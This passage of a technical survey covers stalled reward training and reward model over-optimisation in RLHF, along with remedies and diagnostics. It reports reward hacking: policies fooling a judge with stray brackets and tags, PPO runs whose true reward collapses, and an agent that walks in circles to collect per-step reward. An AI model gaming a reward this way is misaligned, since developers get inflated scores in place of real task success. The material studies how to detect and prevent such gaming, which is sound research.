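Training on the true reward initially makes the best output less likely. The best output's reward is 0.36 above the average, compared with 0.16 for the mediocre output, but the mediocre output is 90 times as likely and so gets a much larger update. As the bad output disappears, the average true reward rises from 0.64 to 0.79 within about 50 units of time. The best output's probability drops below 0.1%, and the average doesn't reach 0.9 until about 6,000 units.

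Training on the faulty proxy gets there in about 35 units, because nothing draws the policy towards the mediocre output. But the true reward first falls from 0.64 to 0.47, since the proxy doesn't score a mediocre output above a bad one. A developer who compared the policies after 25 units would rightly prefer the one trained on the true reward. The proxy's error helps only if training continues past the dip and a reward of 0.8 isn't good enough.

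The theorem compares how long the same two kinds of training take to get close to the maximum true reward. If $p$ is the best output's starting probability, training on the true reward takes at least a constant times $p^{-14/13}$, while training with the mediocre output given the minimum score takes at most a constant times $p^{-1}$. The first time can therefore exceed the second by any factor if $p$ is small enough, but the guaranteed factor grows very slowly. Doubling it requires a $p$ about 8,000 times smaller.

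The formal conditions are also narrow. They imply that the starting policy gives the mediocre output at least 88% of the time and, with the rewards in the table, that it gives the best output with a probability below about one in a million. The example shows that a stall can happen under milder conditions, but we can't infer from the theorem how common stalls are in practice.

This kind of stall complicates the argument that low reward variance makes a reward hard to maximise. In the example, the starting variance is 0.27 under the true reward and 0.04 under the faulty proxy, so a developer who compared them before training would wrongly expect training to be faster with the true reward. The variance under the true reward collapses later, once the policy produces the mediocre output almost every time. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* notes that this holds generally in the theorem's setting.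 Low variance still explains why the policy is stuck, but measuring variance before training wouldn't have predicted the stall.

The policy's chance of getting stuck on a mediocre output also depends on how similar that output is to the best one. If their features point in opposite directions, raising the probability of one lowers that of the other, and the policy may never reach the best output. If they are very similar, learning the mediocre output helps the policy learn the best one, and giving the mediocre output a middling reward may even be necessary. CurriPO relies on a similar effect when it trains on one user's reward to prepare for another's.

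The researchers tested the idea by training the language model Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each imposed two constraints, such as starting the answer with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When the model started out much better at one constraint than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one with partial credit, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When it was about equally likely to meet either constraint at the start, both rewards tended to work well. There were exceptions in which partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so a difference in starting probabilities only suggests that partial credit may fail. For tasks that the model almost never completes, the paper cites earlier work that began with partial credit and later switched to an all-or-nothing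 reward.

### Accuracy weighted by harm

If some errors are harmless, a measure of reward model quality shouldn't penalise them. The harm-aware version of ranking accuracy in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* counts a test example, with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answers $y_k^-$, as correct when

$$\max_k r_\phi(x,y_k^-) \;<\; \max\big\{\,r_\phi(x,y^+),\; \bar V(x)\,\big\}$$

where $\bar V(x)$ is the average proxy reward of the policy's own answers to the prompt. A ranking mistake no longer counts if every rejected answer scores below that average, because training would push those answers down anyway. The measure needs samples from the policy, so one reward model can get different scores for different policies. A further variant gives more weight to answers that the policy is likely to produce.

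The measure can overrate a reward model. It gives full credit to a model that rates both an excellent answer and a bad one below the average, although training will then make the excellent answer less likely too. A reward model could score 100% by rating every answer in the test set below the policy's own answers.

To test the measure, the researchers trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, using RLOO and 13 reward models. They ran each combination three times and used ArmoRM as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than standard accuracy. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually achieved more of the best available gain than choosing by standard accuracy. Weighting by probability didn't consistently help.

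Even so, every rank correlation with the gain in true reward was below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level, so none of these would be significant on its own. Accuracy on the RewardBench 2 test set predicted the gains much worse than accuracy on the training prompts. The classification may be sound even though the measure is weak. Rankings don't show which preferred answers are merely mediocre, so they can't be used to identify the beneficial errors.

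### Reward models that look alike until training

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that separating answers' scores sharply can be dangerous. It compares two Bradley–Terry reward models trained on language-model data in which several annotators judged each pair of answers and often disagreed. One model learned from the share of votes for each answer, and the other only from the majority's choice. If three out of five annotators prefer an answer, the vote shares imply a score gap of about 0.4. Training on the majority's choice amounts to treating the preference as certain, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. The model trained this way did have larger gaps.

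They also fitted a Gaussian reward model, which predicts a mean score $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer. The variance here is uncertainty about a single answer's score, which is not the same as reward variance. The predicted chance that annotators prefer the first answer is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every $r$ and $s$ by the same number leaves this unchanged, so comparisons can't fix the scale.

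Fang and colleagues' remedy is to add two rough labels per answer, which they call anchors. One records whether the answer's quality exceeds a low threshold, and the other whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an answer has a 97.7% chance of exceeding −1 and a 50% chance of exceeding 1. Then the mean is $r = 1$, and −1 is two standard deviations below it, so the standard deviation is $s = 1$.

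They used each reward model for best-of-N, with up to 64 answers, and for PPO on a policy with 1 billion parameters. A larger reward model provided the true reward. The three reward models without anchors performed similarly in best-of-N. Under PPO, true reward soon fell with the majority-label and Gaussian models, while the anchored models stayed stable. Before training, the two that failed had scored slightly higher on RewardBench (75.9% and 73.2%) than the vote-share model (71.7%), but slightly lower on a benchmark of human preferences.

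Fang and colleagues blame exploitation of the reward, which is plausible, but the scale of the scores could explain much of the pattern. Scale doesn't affect best-of-N, which depends only on the order of the scores, but it can affect PPO. Every PPO run used a KL coefficient of 0.02, so if the scores were not rescaled, a reward model with wider gaps between its scores effectively had a weaker KL penalty. The Gaussian model's scale was arbitrary. Adjusting the scores to a common spread, or tuning the penalty for each reward model, would have shown whether anything besides scale contributed to the two failures.

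The success of the anchored models doesn't settle the question either. Their labels came from large language models acting as judges or from an external reward model that scored 93.1% on RewardBench, so the anchors added a lot of knowledge about quality as well as fixing the scale. A plain Bradley–Terry model trained with the same extra labels would have been a useful control.

### A flat start and a flat finish

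Low reward variance flattens the objective around the starting policy. Learning is then slow because the reward is low and small changes to the policy barely raise it. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) deliberately steer training towards flat regions. The two kinds of flatness are compatible because the second comes later in training, at a maximum where the reward is high and small changes barely lower it.

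They argue for flat maxima from the assumption that similar outputs have similar true rewards. If the proxy gives two similar outputs very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. A policy at a sharp peak of the proxy is more likely to produce such pairs than one on a broad plateau. They prove a version of this for policies that draw continuous actions from a normal distribution, as many simulated robots' policies do. But all their experiments use language models, for which similarity between outputs is much harder to define.

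Gradient regularisation subtracts the squared length of the gradient from the objective:

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2$$

where $J$ is the average proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength. To estimate the effect of the extra term, the method takes a small trial step along the gradient, computes the gradient again and compares the two. It reuses the sampled answers, so it adds little time. In one set-up the update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

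In a simple case, penalising large gradients hardly slows training that starts slowly. Suppose a policy with one adjustable parameter gives a right answer with probability $s$ and otherwise a wrong one. The penalty multiplies its update by $1 - 2\gamma s(1-s)(1-2s)$. With $\gamma = 1$, this slows training by 0.2% when $s$ is 0.1%. The slowdown peaks at 19%, when $s$ is about 21%, and the penalty speeds training up once $s$ is above 50%. However, the penalty doesn't help the policy leave a flat region, whether at the start of training or on a plateau around a mediocre output.

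Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A program checked the answers in some runs, and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model judged them in others. The table shows the policies' true accuracy. Results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy are averages over three runs.

| Training | Program, 0.5B policy | Program, 1.5B policy | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy |
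|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty shows the trade-off. It protected the larger policy when the judge could be fooled with stray brackets and tags, but it lowered the smaller policy's result by 8 points when the reward was reliable. Gradient regularisation did better than no regularisation in all four columns, so its protection caused no visible loss in final accuracy. With learned reward models on a set of general instructions, it also beat the KL penalty at all three policy sizes. The gap was clearest at 3 billion parameters, where its win rate was 59.2%, compared with 52.8% for the KL penalty.

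Ackermann and colleagues also tried resetting the reference policy of the KL penalty to the current policy at regular intervals. On a summarisation task, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, but it made no difference for a different, 1.5-billion-parameter model. After each reset, the reward climbed and then levelled off. The gradient began to shrink only after the reward had levelled off, and the reward model's error on the policy's current outputs shrank with it. Some training after the reward stopped rising was therefore useful, though a developer watching only the reward curve would have missed this. The resets also slowed training, which took many more steps.

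They acknowledge that gradient regularisation could favour a maximum that is flat but wrong. A bias towards long answers might create such a maximum, since answers similar to a long one are also long and score about as well. The method should therefore work best against narrow tricks and may do little against broad biases like this one.

### Ensembles and pessimism

Another approach is to discount high scores that look unreliable. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models on the same data and used either their lowest score or their average score minus a penalty for disagreement as the reward. In a set-up based on Gao and colleagues' work, this almost eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-N. Under PPO it reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance.

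Averaging an ensemble of reward models can lower reward variance without slowing the rise in true reward. If each model's score is the true reward plus an independent error with the same variance as the true reward, averaging five models cuts the total variance by 40%, and all of the reduction comes from the errors. By the formula for the true reward's rate of change, the expected initial speed is the same as with one model. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement, by contrast, can also hold back good outputs whose scores differ between models.

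In practice, reward models' errors aren't independent. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it, because their members shared some of the same mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a single reward model and measure how unusual each answer looks to it. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The prediction error $\alpha(x,y)$ tends to be larger for unusual answers, and best-of-N then picks the answer with the highest

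$$r_\phi(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y)$$

with $\lambda$ here setting the strength of the pessimism. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K problems and then also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). A 3-billion-parameter language model wrote the answers. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

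| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with pessimism | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Pessimism alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Pessimism clearly reduced exploitation, although accuracy with the combined score still fell a little from its peak. On GSM8K, the combination worked best when the penalty had 60% to 80% of the weight. On the other two tests, it was best to choose the most typical answer and ignore the reward model's score. Part of the gain may come from format. In an example that Yu and colleagues analyse, the answer with the highest reward is wrong and lacks the required final line, while the answer chosen with pessimism is correct and includes it. Fang and colleagues similarly improved best-of-N by using a low estimate of each answer's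 score from their Gaussian reward models.

These results can't show whether pessimism slows learning, because nobody trained a policy with it. There is reason to expect that it would, since pessimism subtracts almost the same kind of prediction error that Kim and Choi added as an exploration bonus. If a policy's best answers are rare and unusual, a pessimistic reward may make them even rarer before the policy can learn from them. This matters less in best-of-N, because passing over an answer doesn't make it less likely to be sampled again.

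### Fresh labels

The remedies so far leave the reward model's mistakes in place. Developers can instead collect comparisons of the trained policy's outputs, refit the reward model and train again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this with language models and simulated preferences in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but performance gains also shrank.

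Restarting each round from the original policy was the safest option, but it limited how far optimisation could go. Other starting policies kept more of the earlier progress, but often failed to recover if an early round had over-optimised. Kim and Choi's results show how much a warm-started policy can gain from earlier training on another reward, but it can also inherit bad behaviour from that training.

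Fresh labels don't necessarily slow learning within a round, and they may speed it up, because the new comparisons concern outputs that the policy actually produces. However, they require more annotation and repeated training, and they can't correct the reward model's mistakes about good outputs that the policy never samples.

### When the trade-off is real

Easier maximisation leads to more exploitation when the wider gaps between scores include errors that the policy can reach within its budget, the developer sets the budget and the KL penalty without adjusting them to the scale of the scores, and nobody checks the true reward closely enough to stop training in time. All three conditions are common in practice, and Fang and colleagues' PPO runs may well be an example.

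If one of them fails, the trade-off weakens. When a reward model's scores are accurate but tightly clustered, rescaling them can speed up learning without adding errors, as long as the gaps between scores are larger than the noise. Using an ensemble of reward models with independent errors makes the reward harder to exploit without slowing the expected initial rise in true reward. Gradient regularisation also improved final accuracy with both reliable and unreliable rewards, although Ackermann and colleagues' tables don't show how quickly each run reached it.

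A hard-to-optimise reward is not necessarily safe either. Slow training protects only against reward errors that the policy doesn't get far enough to exploit. If the initial policy often gives a bad answer that has a middling score, it can move to that answer early in training and then stall, exploiting the reward without coming close to maximising it.

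## How to find out why a reward has stopped rising

A proxy reward can level off for several reasons. The policy may already be close to the best score. The reward model may barely distinguish between the policy's outputs, or the policy may never produce better ones. The optimiser may fail to reinforce good outputs when they appear, or the run may be too short. Each problem needs a different fix, but all of them can produce the same flat curve.

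It makes sense to check for ordinary bugs first, then run the tests that only score outputs, which take little compute, and leave retraining until last. When a reward is stuck at zero, Verma first checks whether scores within a group differ at all, then checks the code that extracts the answer and any reward for format.

### Compare the proxy with an independent score

Researchers can generate answers to the same held-out prompts with checkpoints from several points in the run, then have people grade them without knowing which checkpoint produced each answer. A stronger reward model can replace the graders if it was trained on different data.

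| Proxy reward | Independent score | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Over-optimisation |
| Rises | Flat | The proxy rewards something irrelevant, perhaps because good outputs never appear |
| Flat | Flat and low | Training has stalled |
| Flat | Flat and near the best known | Training has succeeded |
| Flat | Rises | The policy is improving in ways the proxy misses |

An independent scorer can still share the reward model's biases, such as favouring long answers. Small samples can also mislead. Verma mentions a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and a comparison on 36 examples whose ranking changed when the test grew to 500. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 examples and 2 with 500. A flat average curve may combine prompts that are improving with prompts that are getting worse.

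### Measure the spread of scores and count the ties

If training has stalled, the next thing to measure is the variance of the reward for each prompt, using outputs sampled from the current policy rather than from the reward model's training data. Comparing reward models requires first dividing each one's scores by their standard deviation over a shared pool of outputs. Eight samples per prompt give a rough estimate. With normally distributed scores, the estimated standard deviation has a standard error of about 27%, compared with 9% for 64 samples.

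Low reward variance supports Razin and colleagues' explanation that the objective is flat, but it doesn't show whether the reward model is missing real differences between outputs or the outputs are equally good. High variance can also mislead, because the reward may depend on length or wording. One check is to reword an answer without changing its content and see how much its score changes.

Groups whose answers all get the same score should be counted separately, because they give training no signal. If a program checks the answers, the count should distinguish all-correct groups from all-wrong ones, since only all-wrong groups suggest poor coverage. If a learned judge scores the answers, ties may just mean that its scale is too coarse.

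### A judge that agrees overall but not within a prompt

A judge can agree closely with a reference score overall and still be poor at telling apart answers to the same prompt. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt have true scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and two answers to a hard prompt have true scores of 0.2 and 0.1. A judge that scores them 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 has an overall correlation of 0.96 with the true scores but ranks the worse answer higher both times. The correlation is high because the judge gives higher scores to answers to the easier prompt, but that difference between prompts contributes nothing to policy-gradient training.

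Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from similar Llama policies, and GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with stored reference scores across all answers, but at only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt achieved 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

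Differences between prompts accounted for about three quarters of the variance in the judge's scores and four fifths of the variance in the reference scores. The judge used only about 20 different scores and tied 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt, compared with 16% for the reference scores.

Breaking ties helps only if the judge can detect a real difference. On 500 of the prompts, averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but the share of correct choices rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Asking the judge to compare two answers directly worked much better in a test with 7,000 pairs, where it raised the share of the possible gain from 21.1% to 61.2%. (Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which makes both figures look better.)

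Direct comparison lost its advantage in a stricter test in which the judge compared all four answers with one another. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, direct comparison achieved 12.3% of the possible gain, against 26.2% for separate scores. With GPT-5, it achieved 68.6%, against 79.8%. The GPT-5 test had only 40 prompts, and its 79.8% for separate scores is so far above the 21.0% in the main audit that the two results can't be closely comparable.

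Landesberg also rounded the scores to 20 levels, found no change, and concluded that coarse scoring isn't the whole explanation. But the judge already used only about 20 levels, so this test could hardly have shown an effect.

The main audit compared answers from different policies, whereas training compares answers from one. A pilot tested four answers from a single policy, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 as the reference. The correlation between their scores was 0.70 overall but 0.29 within prompts, and the pilot achieved only 2.2% of the possible gain. It had just 24 prompts. Neither study trained a policy, so any effect on training speed is an inference.

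### Compare on-policy with off-policy accuracy

A reward model can be accurate on its original test pairs but inaccurate on the outputs the policy now produces. You can check for this by collecting new labels for pairs of on-policy outputs and comparing the reward model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on off-policy pairs. Much lower accuracy on the on-policy pairs supports the explanation that the reward is inaccurate, particularly if accuracy falls further at later checkpoints.

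On-policy pairs are often closer in quality, which lowers accuracy even for a perfect reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators choose the better answer 88% of the time when the true reward gap is 2, so 88% is the highest accuracy any reward model could achieve against their labels. With a gap of 0.2, the limit is 55%. Estimating the limit requires several labels per pair.

Easy pairs, by contrast, inflate the judge's measured accuracy. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answers to the main audit, the judge's agreement with the reference on untied pairs rose from 67.6% to 88.2%, and the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, even though the judge was no better at choosing between the similar answers.

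### Raise N in best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling can distinguish a failure of optimisation from a lack of good outputs. The test is to take the policy from the point where the reward stopped rising, sample up to 1,000 outputs per prompt, and record the highest proxy reward as N, the number of samples, grows. If one output in 1,000 succeeds, the chance of at least one success among 1,000 samples is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

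A high best score beside a flat training curve points to the optimiser, since good outputs exist and training isn't reinforcing them. A flat best score points to low output coverage. There are four ways to misread the result:

- The best score from a learned reward model almost always creeps up. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 8 is about 1.4 standard deviations above the average and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The score of a known good answer gives a better idea of what counts as high.
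- The value of N matters. If the best score jumps only near N = 1,000, groups of eight will hardly ever contain the good output, so coverage is still a problem.
- If all 1,000 samples fail, the success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.
- The winning output may exploit an error in the reward model, so it needs an independent grade.

It also helps to pick the best answers from the same samples using an independent score. If these are much better than the answers the reward model picks, the policy can produce good answers, but the reward model ranks worse ones above them.

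### When a user's own reward model selects worse answers

*Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026) made this comparison for individual users. A 4-billion-parameter language model, prompted with examples of the user's past writing, wrote up to 30 candidates for each request, and a reward model chose one. The true reward was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the text the user actually wrote. The tests covered 30 users for each of two short writing tasks and 20 for each of three longer ones.

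With perfect selection from $N$ answers, results improved roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln N}$, so the policies could produce better answers. For scholarly titles, a global reward model fitted to all users' data did no better than random choice. For product reviews, reward models fitted to individual users did worse than the global one.

To explain these results, Zhang and He approximate the average gain from best-of-N as

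$$\underbrace{(1-\alpha)\big[(1-\beta)\,\bar\rho_+ - \beta\,|\bar\rho_-|\big]}_{\text{share of the best possible gain}}\;\bar\sigma\, c\,\sqrt{\ln N}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of users for whom the reward model's scores correlate below 0.1 with the true reward. Among the remaining users, $\beta$ is the share of requests for which the correlation across candidates is negative, and $\bar\rho_+$ and $\bar\rho_-$ are the average positive and negative correlations. $\bar\sigma$ is the average spread of the true reward, and $c$ is a constant. The table gives the resulting shares of the best possible gain.

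| Task | Global reward model | One per user | One per user, with predicted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 2% | 9% | 47% |
| Scholarly titles | 4% | 9% | 31% |
| Abstracts | 11% | 36% | 75% |
| Posts on a topic | 38% | 22% | 77% |
| Product reviews | 46% | 16% | 76% |

The user-specific models did worse than the global model on two of the five tasks. For product reviews, a quarter of the users had reward models that gave nearly constant, uninformative scores, while the global model did so for no user. Zhang and He attribute the poor result to this collapse. But by their own formula, removing it would raise the share only from 16% to 21%, still far below the global model's 46%. Most of the shortfall came from the other users, whose positive correlations were weaker than the global model's (0.32 against 0.49) and who had more requests with a negative correlation (19% against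 4%).

Collapse was more common when a user's candidates differed little in quality. For news headlines, it affected five of the 15 users with the least variation and one of the 15 with the most. If the training scores are almost equal, a model trained to minimise squared error can achieve a low error by always predicting their average. With the remedy in the last column, the model predicts a variance as well as a mean, which gives less weight to examples it can't predict. This eliminated collapse on all five tasks.

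The formula's predictions were off by about 3% on average and 8.8% at worst. These errors are percentages of the whole ROUGE score, which sometimes had little room to improve. In one test with abstracts, even perfect selection raised it by only about 12%. The correlations came from the same validation data as the curves they were used to predict, so this is more a check on the formula than a forecast.

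Landesberg's data provide some independent support. If the relationship between scores and true reward is linear, the share of the possible gain achieved should roughly equal the within-prompt correlation. For five judges, the correlations were 0.70, 0.47, 0.42, 0.27 and 0.23, and the shares were 69%, 44%, 48%, 24% and 19%.

Zhang and He tested selection, not training, for which the size of the score differences matters too.

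### Retrain from another start, then for longer

The most direct way to test whether the starting policy is the problem is to keep the reward model fixed and start training from a different policy, such as one fine-tuned on a few good answers or one already trained on a related reward. If the score then rises, training can improve this reward from some starting policies, and the original one was at least part of the problem.

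The gain during reinforcement learning is a better measure than the final score, and total training should be equal across the runs being compared, as in Kim and Choi's test with a shuffled curriculum.

Training for longer is a simple test that researchers can easily forget. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained simulated robots and grid-world agents with PPO and tried to improve results by changing the reward. In the Hopper task, average return after 1,000 episodes was 453 with the standard reward and between 462 and 549 with alternative rewards. Training on the standard reward for 1,600 episodes gave 882. By contrast, in the DoorKey-8×8 puzzle, where an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, 50% more training without extra rewards raised the success rate only from 2.3% to 4.7%.

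Testing an exploration bonus can give a misleading result if the bonus has the wrong strength. On a smaller version of the puzzle, the agent succeeded 99.8% of the time without a bonus. Adding a random network distillation bonus with a coefficient of 0.1 cut this to about 15%, while a coefficient of 0.01 gave 100%. On DoorKey-8×8, the agent failed to solve the puzzle at any of the three strengths tried. A failure at one strength is therefore weak evidence about whether exploration is the problem, and even failures at several strengths don't rule out that a better exploration method would work.

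With enough computing power, a developer can also train on several reward functions with several random seeds each. Wang and colleagues used five reward functions with five seeds each. On DoorKey-8×8, the choice of reward function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in results, with an interval from 66% to 100%. For Hopper, the estimate was 7%, but the interval ran from 0% to 63%. Changing the reward therefore looks promising on DoorKey-8×8, but the cause remains unclear on Hopper.

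### A worked case

Suppose a developer trains a language model to explain legal letters in plain English, and after 500 steps the proxy reward has hardly changed. The numbers below are invented. The proxy scores have a standard deviation of 1 over the shared pool.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Human grade, out of 5 | 2.0 before and after training; lawyers' answers get 4.5 |
| Standard deviation of the proxy within a prompt | 0.05 |
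| Effect of rewording an answer | 0.01 |
| Groups with identical scores | None |
| Off-policy accuracy | 79% |
| On-policy accuracy | 56%, where the highest possible is about 57% |
| Best proxy score among 1,000 answers | 0.16 above the policy's average; lawyers' answers are 2.4 above it |
| Human grade of those best answers | 2.1 |
| Three times as many steps | Grade stays at 2.0 |
| Exploration bonus, three strengths | Grades between 2.0 and 2.1 |
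| Fine-tuning on 200 lawyers' answers to other letters | Grade of 2.6, then 4.0 after the same reinforcement learning |

The human grades rule out both success and over-optimisation. The reward model can recognise a good answer, since it scores lawyers' answers far above the policy's. The policy's own answers differ very little in quality, which explains the low spread and the drop in accuracy from 79% to 56%. A faulty reward model could also cause both, but 56% is almost the highest accuracy possible with these labels.

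The best of 1,000 answers is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, as expected from a normal distribution, so there is no sign of a small group of much better answers. Longer training and exploration bonuses don't help. Fine-tuning on good answers does, and reinforcement learning with the same reward model then adds a further 1.4 points, so the diagnosis is low output coverage.

One or two different results would change the diagnosis. If the best of eight answers had scored 2 points above the average and received a grade of 4, the optimiser would be the most likely cause. If the reward model had scored lawyers' answers no higher than the policy's, the developer would need to repair the reward model first.

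### Repairing a reward from its symptoms

Wang and colleagues automated part of this process for rewards that a language model writes as code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward function, and PPO trained an agent on it for 500 episodes. A program then applied fixed rules to the results, and Claude revised its code up to three times before a full run of 3,000 episodes.

One rule flagged an average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20%, a sign that the agent was collecting rewards without completing the task. Another flagged values below 0.1 on both measures, a sign that the extra rewards were too weak. A third checked for a plateau, but it needed more than 1,000 trial episodes, so it never applied in the usual 500-episode trials. In one case that fits the first rule, the code gave a reward of 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, solving the puzzle only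 about 5% of the time.

The table gives success rates over ten random seeds. KeyCorridor is another puzzle that involves finding a key.

| Reward | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Only for reaching the goal | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Written once by the language model | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised using performance figures | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised using figures and a general list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
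| Revised using figures, the list and a specific diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Written by a person | 100% | 29.2% |

The general list seems to account for much of the improvement. Adding a specific diagnosis gave higher averages, but the differences were not statistically significant. In a fairer comparison, the language model had the list and a full description of the interface from the start, so only the revisions differed. Across three language models and two puzzles, revision changed the success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences was significant after correction for multiple tests.

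With the same number of language model calls and training episodes, searching among several candidate rewards reached 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for diagnosis. These differences, too, could be due to chance.

The rules sometimes caused harm. Running tasks have no success signal, so the program recorded a success rate of zero however well the robot ran. Returns of around 2,000 set off the first rule after every trial, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward. A replacement rule based on trends in the return stopped these false alarms but didn't reliably improve the robots. Even on KeyCorridor, removing the first rule raised success from 71% to 100% in a test with three seeds. Early success can be low because the agent is still learning, and a fixed threshold doesn't distinguish this from exploitation.

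### What reward distances and surface plots leave out

If the true reward is available, as in a simulation, a developer can measure the learned reward's distance from it. EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) first removes differences due to potential-based shaping. It then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over a chosen distribution of moves and reports the distance as $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances that also remove shaping and put both rewards on a common scale. A STARC distance of zero means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and a small distance limits the worst-case loss from maximising one instead of the other.

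These distances help to predict what would happen if training succeeded. They don't measure how hard training will be, because they are designed to ignore shaping and scale, which can both affect learning speed. The three reward functions for the corridor with states A, B and C are at distance zero from one another, but one penalises the correct first step by 4.5.

The EPIC distance also depends on the distribution of answers used to compute it. In the example with a poor, a decent and a best answer, model A ranked all three correctly, but the true reward initially rose 95 times faster under model B. If the three answers count equally, the distance from the true reward is 0.25 for A and 0.50 for B. If they are weighted by the starting policy's probabilities, it is 0.55 for A and 0.05 for B. B's smaller distance then matches the faster rise in true reward, but multiplying B's scores by 0.001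 would make its gradient 1,000 times smaller without changing its distance.

A reward-surface plot shows how the average reward changes as the policy's parameters change. To make one, the developer picks two directions in parameter space, moves the policy by various amounts along each, and plots the average reward at every point. The plot can reveal a plateau or a sudden drop near the current policy.

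But the plot shows a two-dimensional slice through a space that may have millions of dimensions. In a million dimensions, the slope along a random direction is typically about 0.1% of the slope along the gradient, so a random slice can look flat even where training would make rapid progress. Plotting along the gradient avoids this problem but shows only how the reward changes in that direction. A dip in reward on the straight line between a failed policy and a successful one doesn't prove that training is trapped, because a curved path may go round it. The plot is also noisy because each point is an average over a limited number of outputs.

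### When the average hides an unserved user

With many users, even an accurate diagnosis of the average can miss the people who need help. For satisfaction scored from 0 to 1, the Nash mean is the geometric mean across users, which Kim and Choi reported as Nash satisfaction.

| Population | Mean | Nash mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 users at 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 9 users at 0.60, one at 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
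| 5 users at 0.90, 5 at 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 99 users at 0.60, one at 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.01 |

The mean can't distinguish the first three populations. The Nash mean shows that something is wrong in the second and third, but not whether one user is unserved or half the users are poorly served. The one unserved user among 100 in the last population has little effect on it. The Nash mean is also very sensitive to small changes in values near zero. If the unserved user's value in the second population fell from 0.01 to 0.001, the Nash mean would drop by about a fifth, although that user would barely notice.

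The minimum satisfaction score shows how the worst-served user is doing but not how the others are, and measurement noise tends to lower it. If 100 users all have a true satisfaction of 0.50 and each measurement has a standard error of 0.05, the lowest measurement will be about 0.37 on average. Measuring the lowest-scoring users again would show whether they are really worse off.

The same problem affects averages of diagnostic measures. For product reviews, Zhang and He's user-specific reward models had a higher average correlation with the true reward than the global model (0.43 against 0.40), even though they failed a quarter of the users. Reward variance, accuracy and best-of-N curves therefore need to be calculated separately for the users with the worst results.
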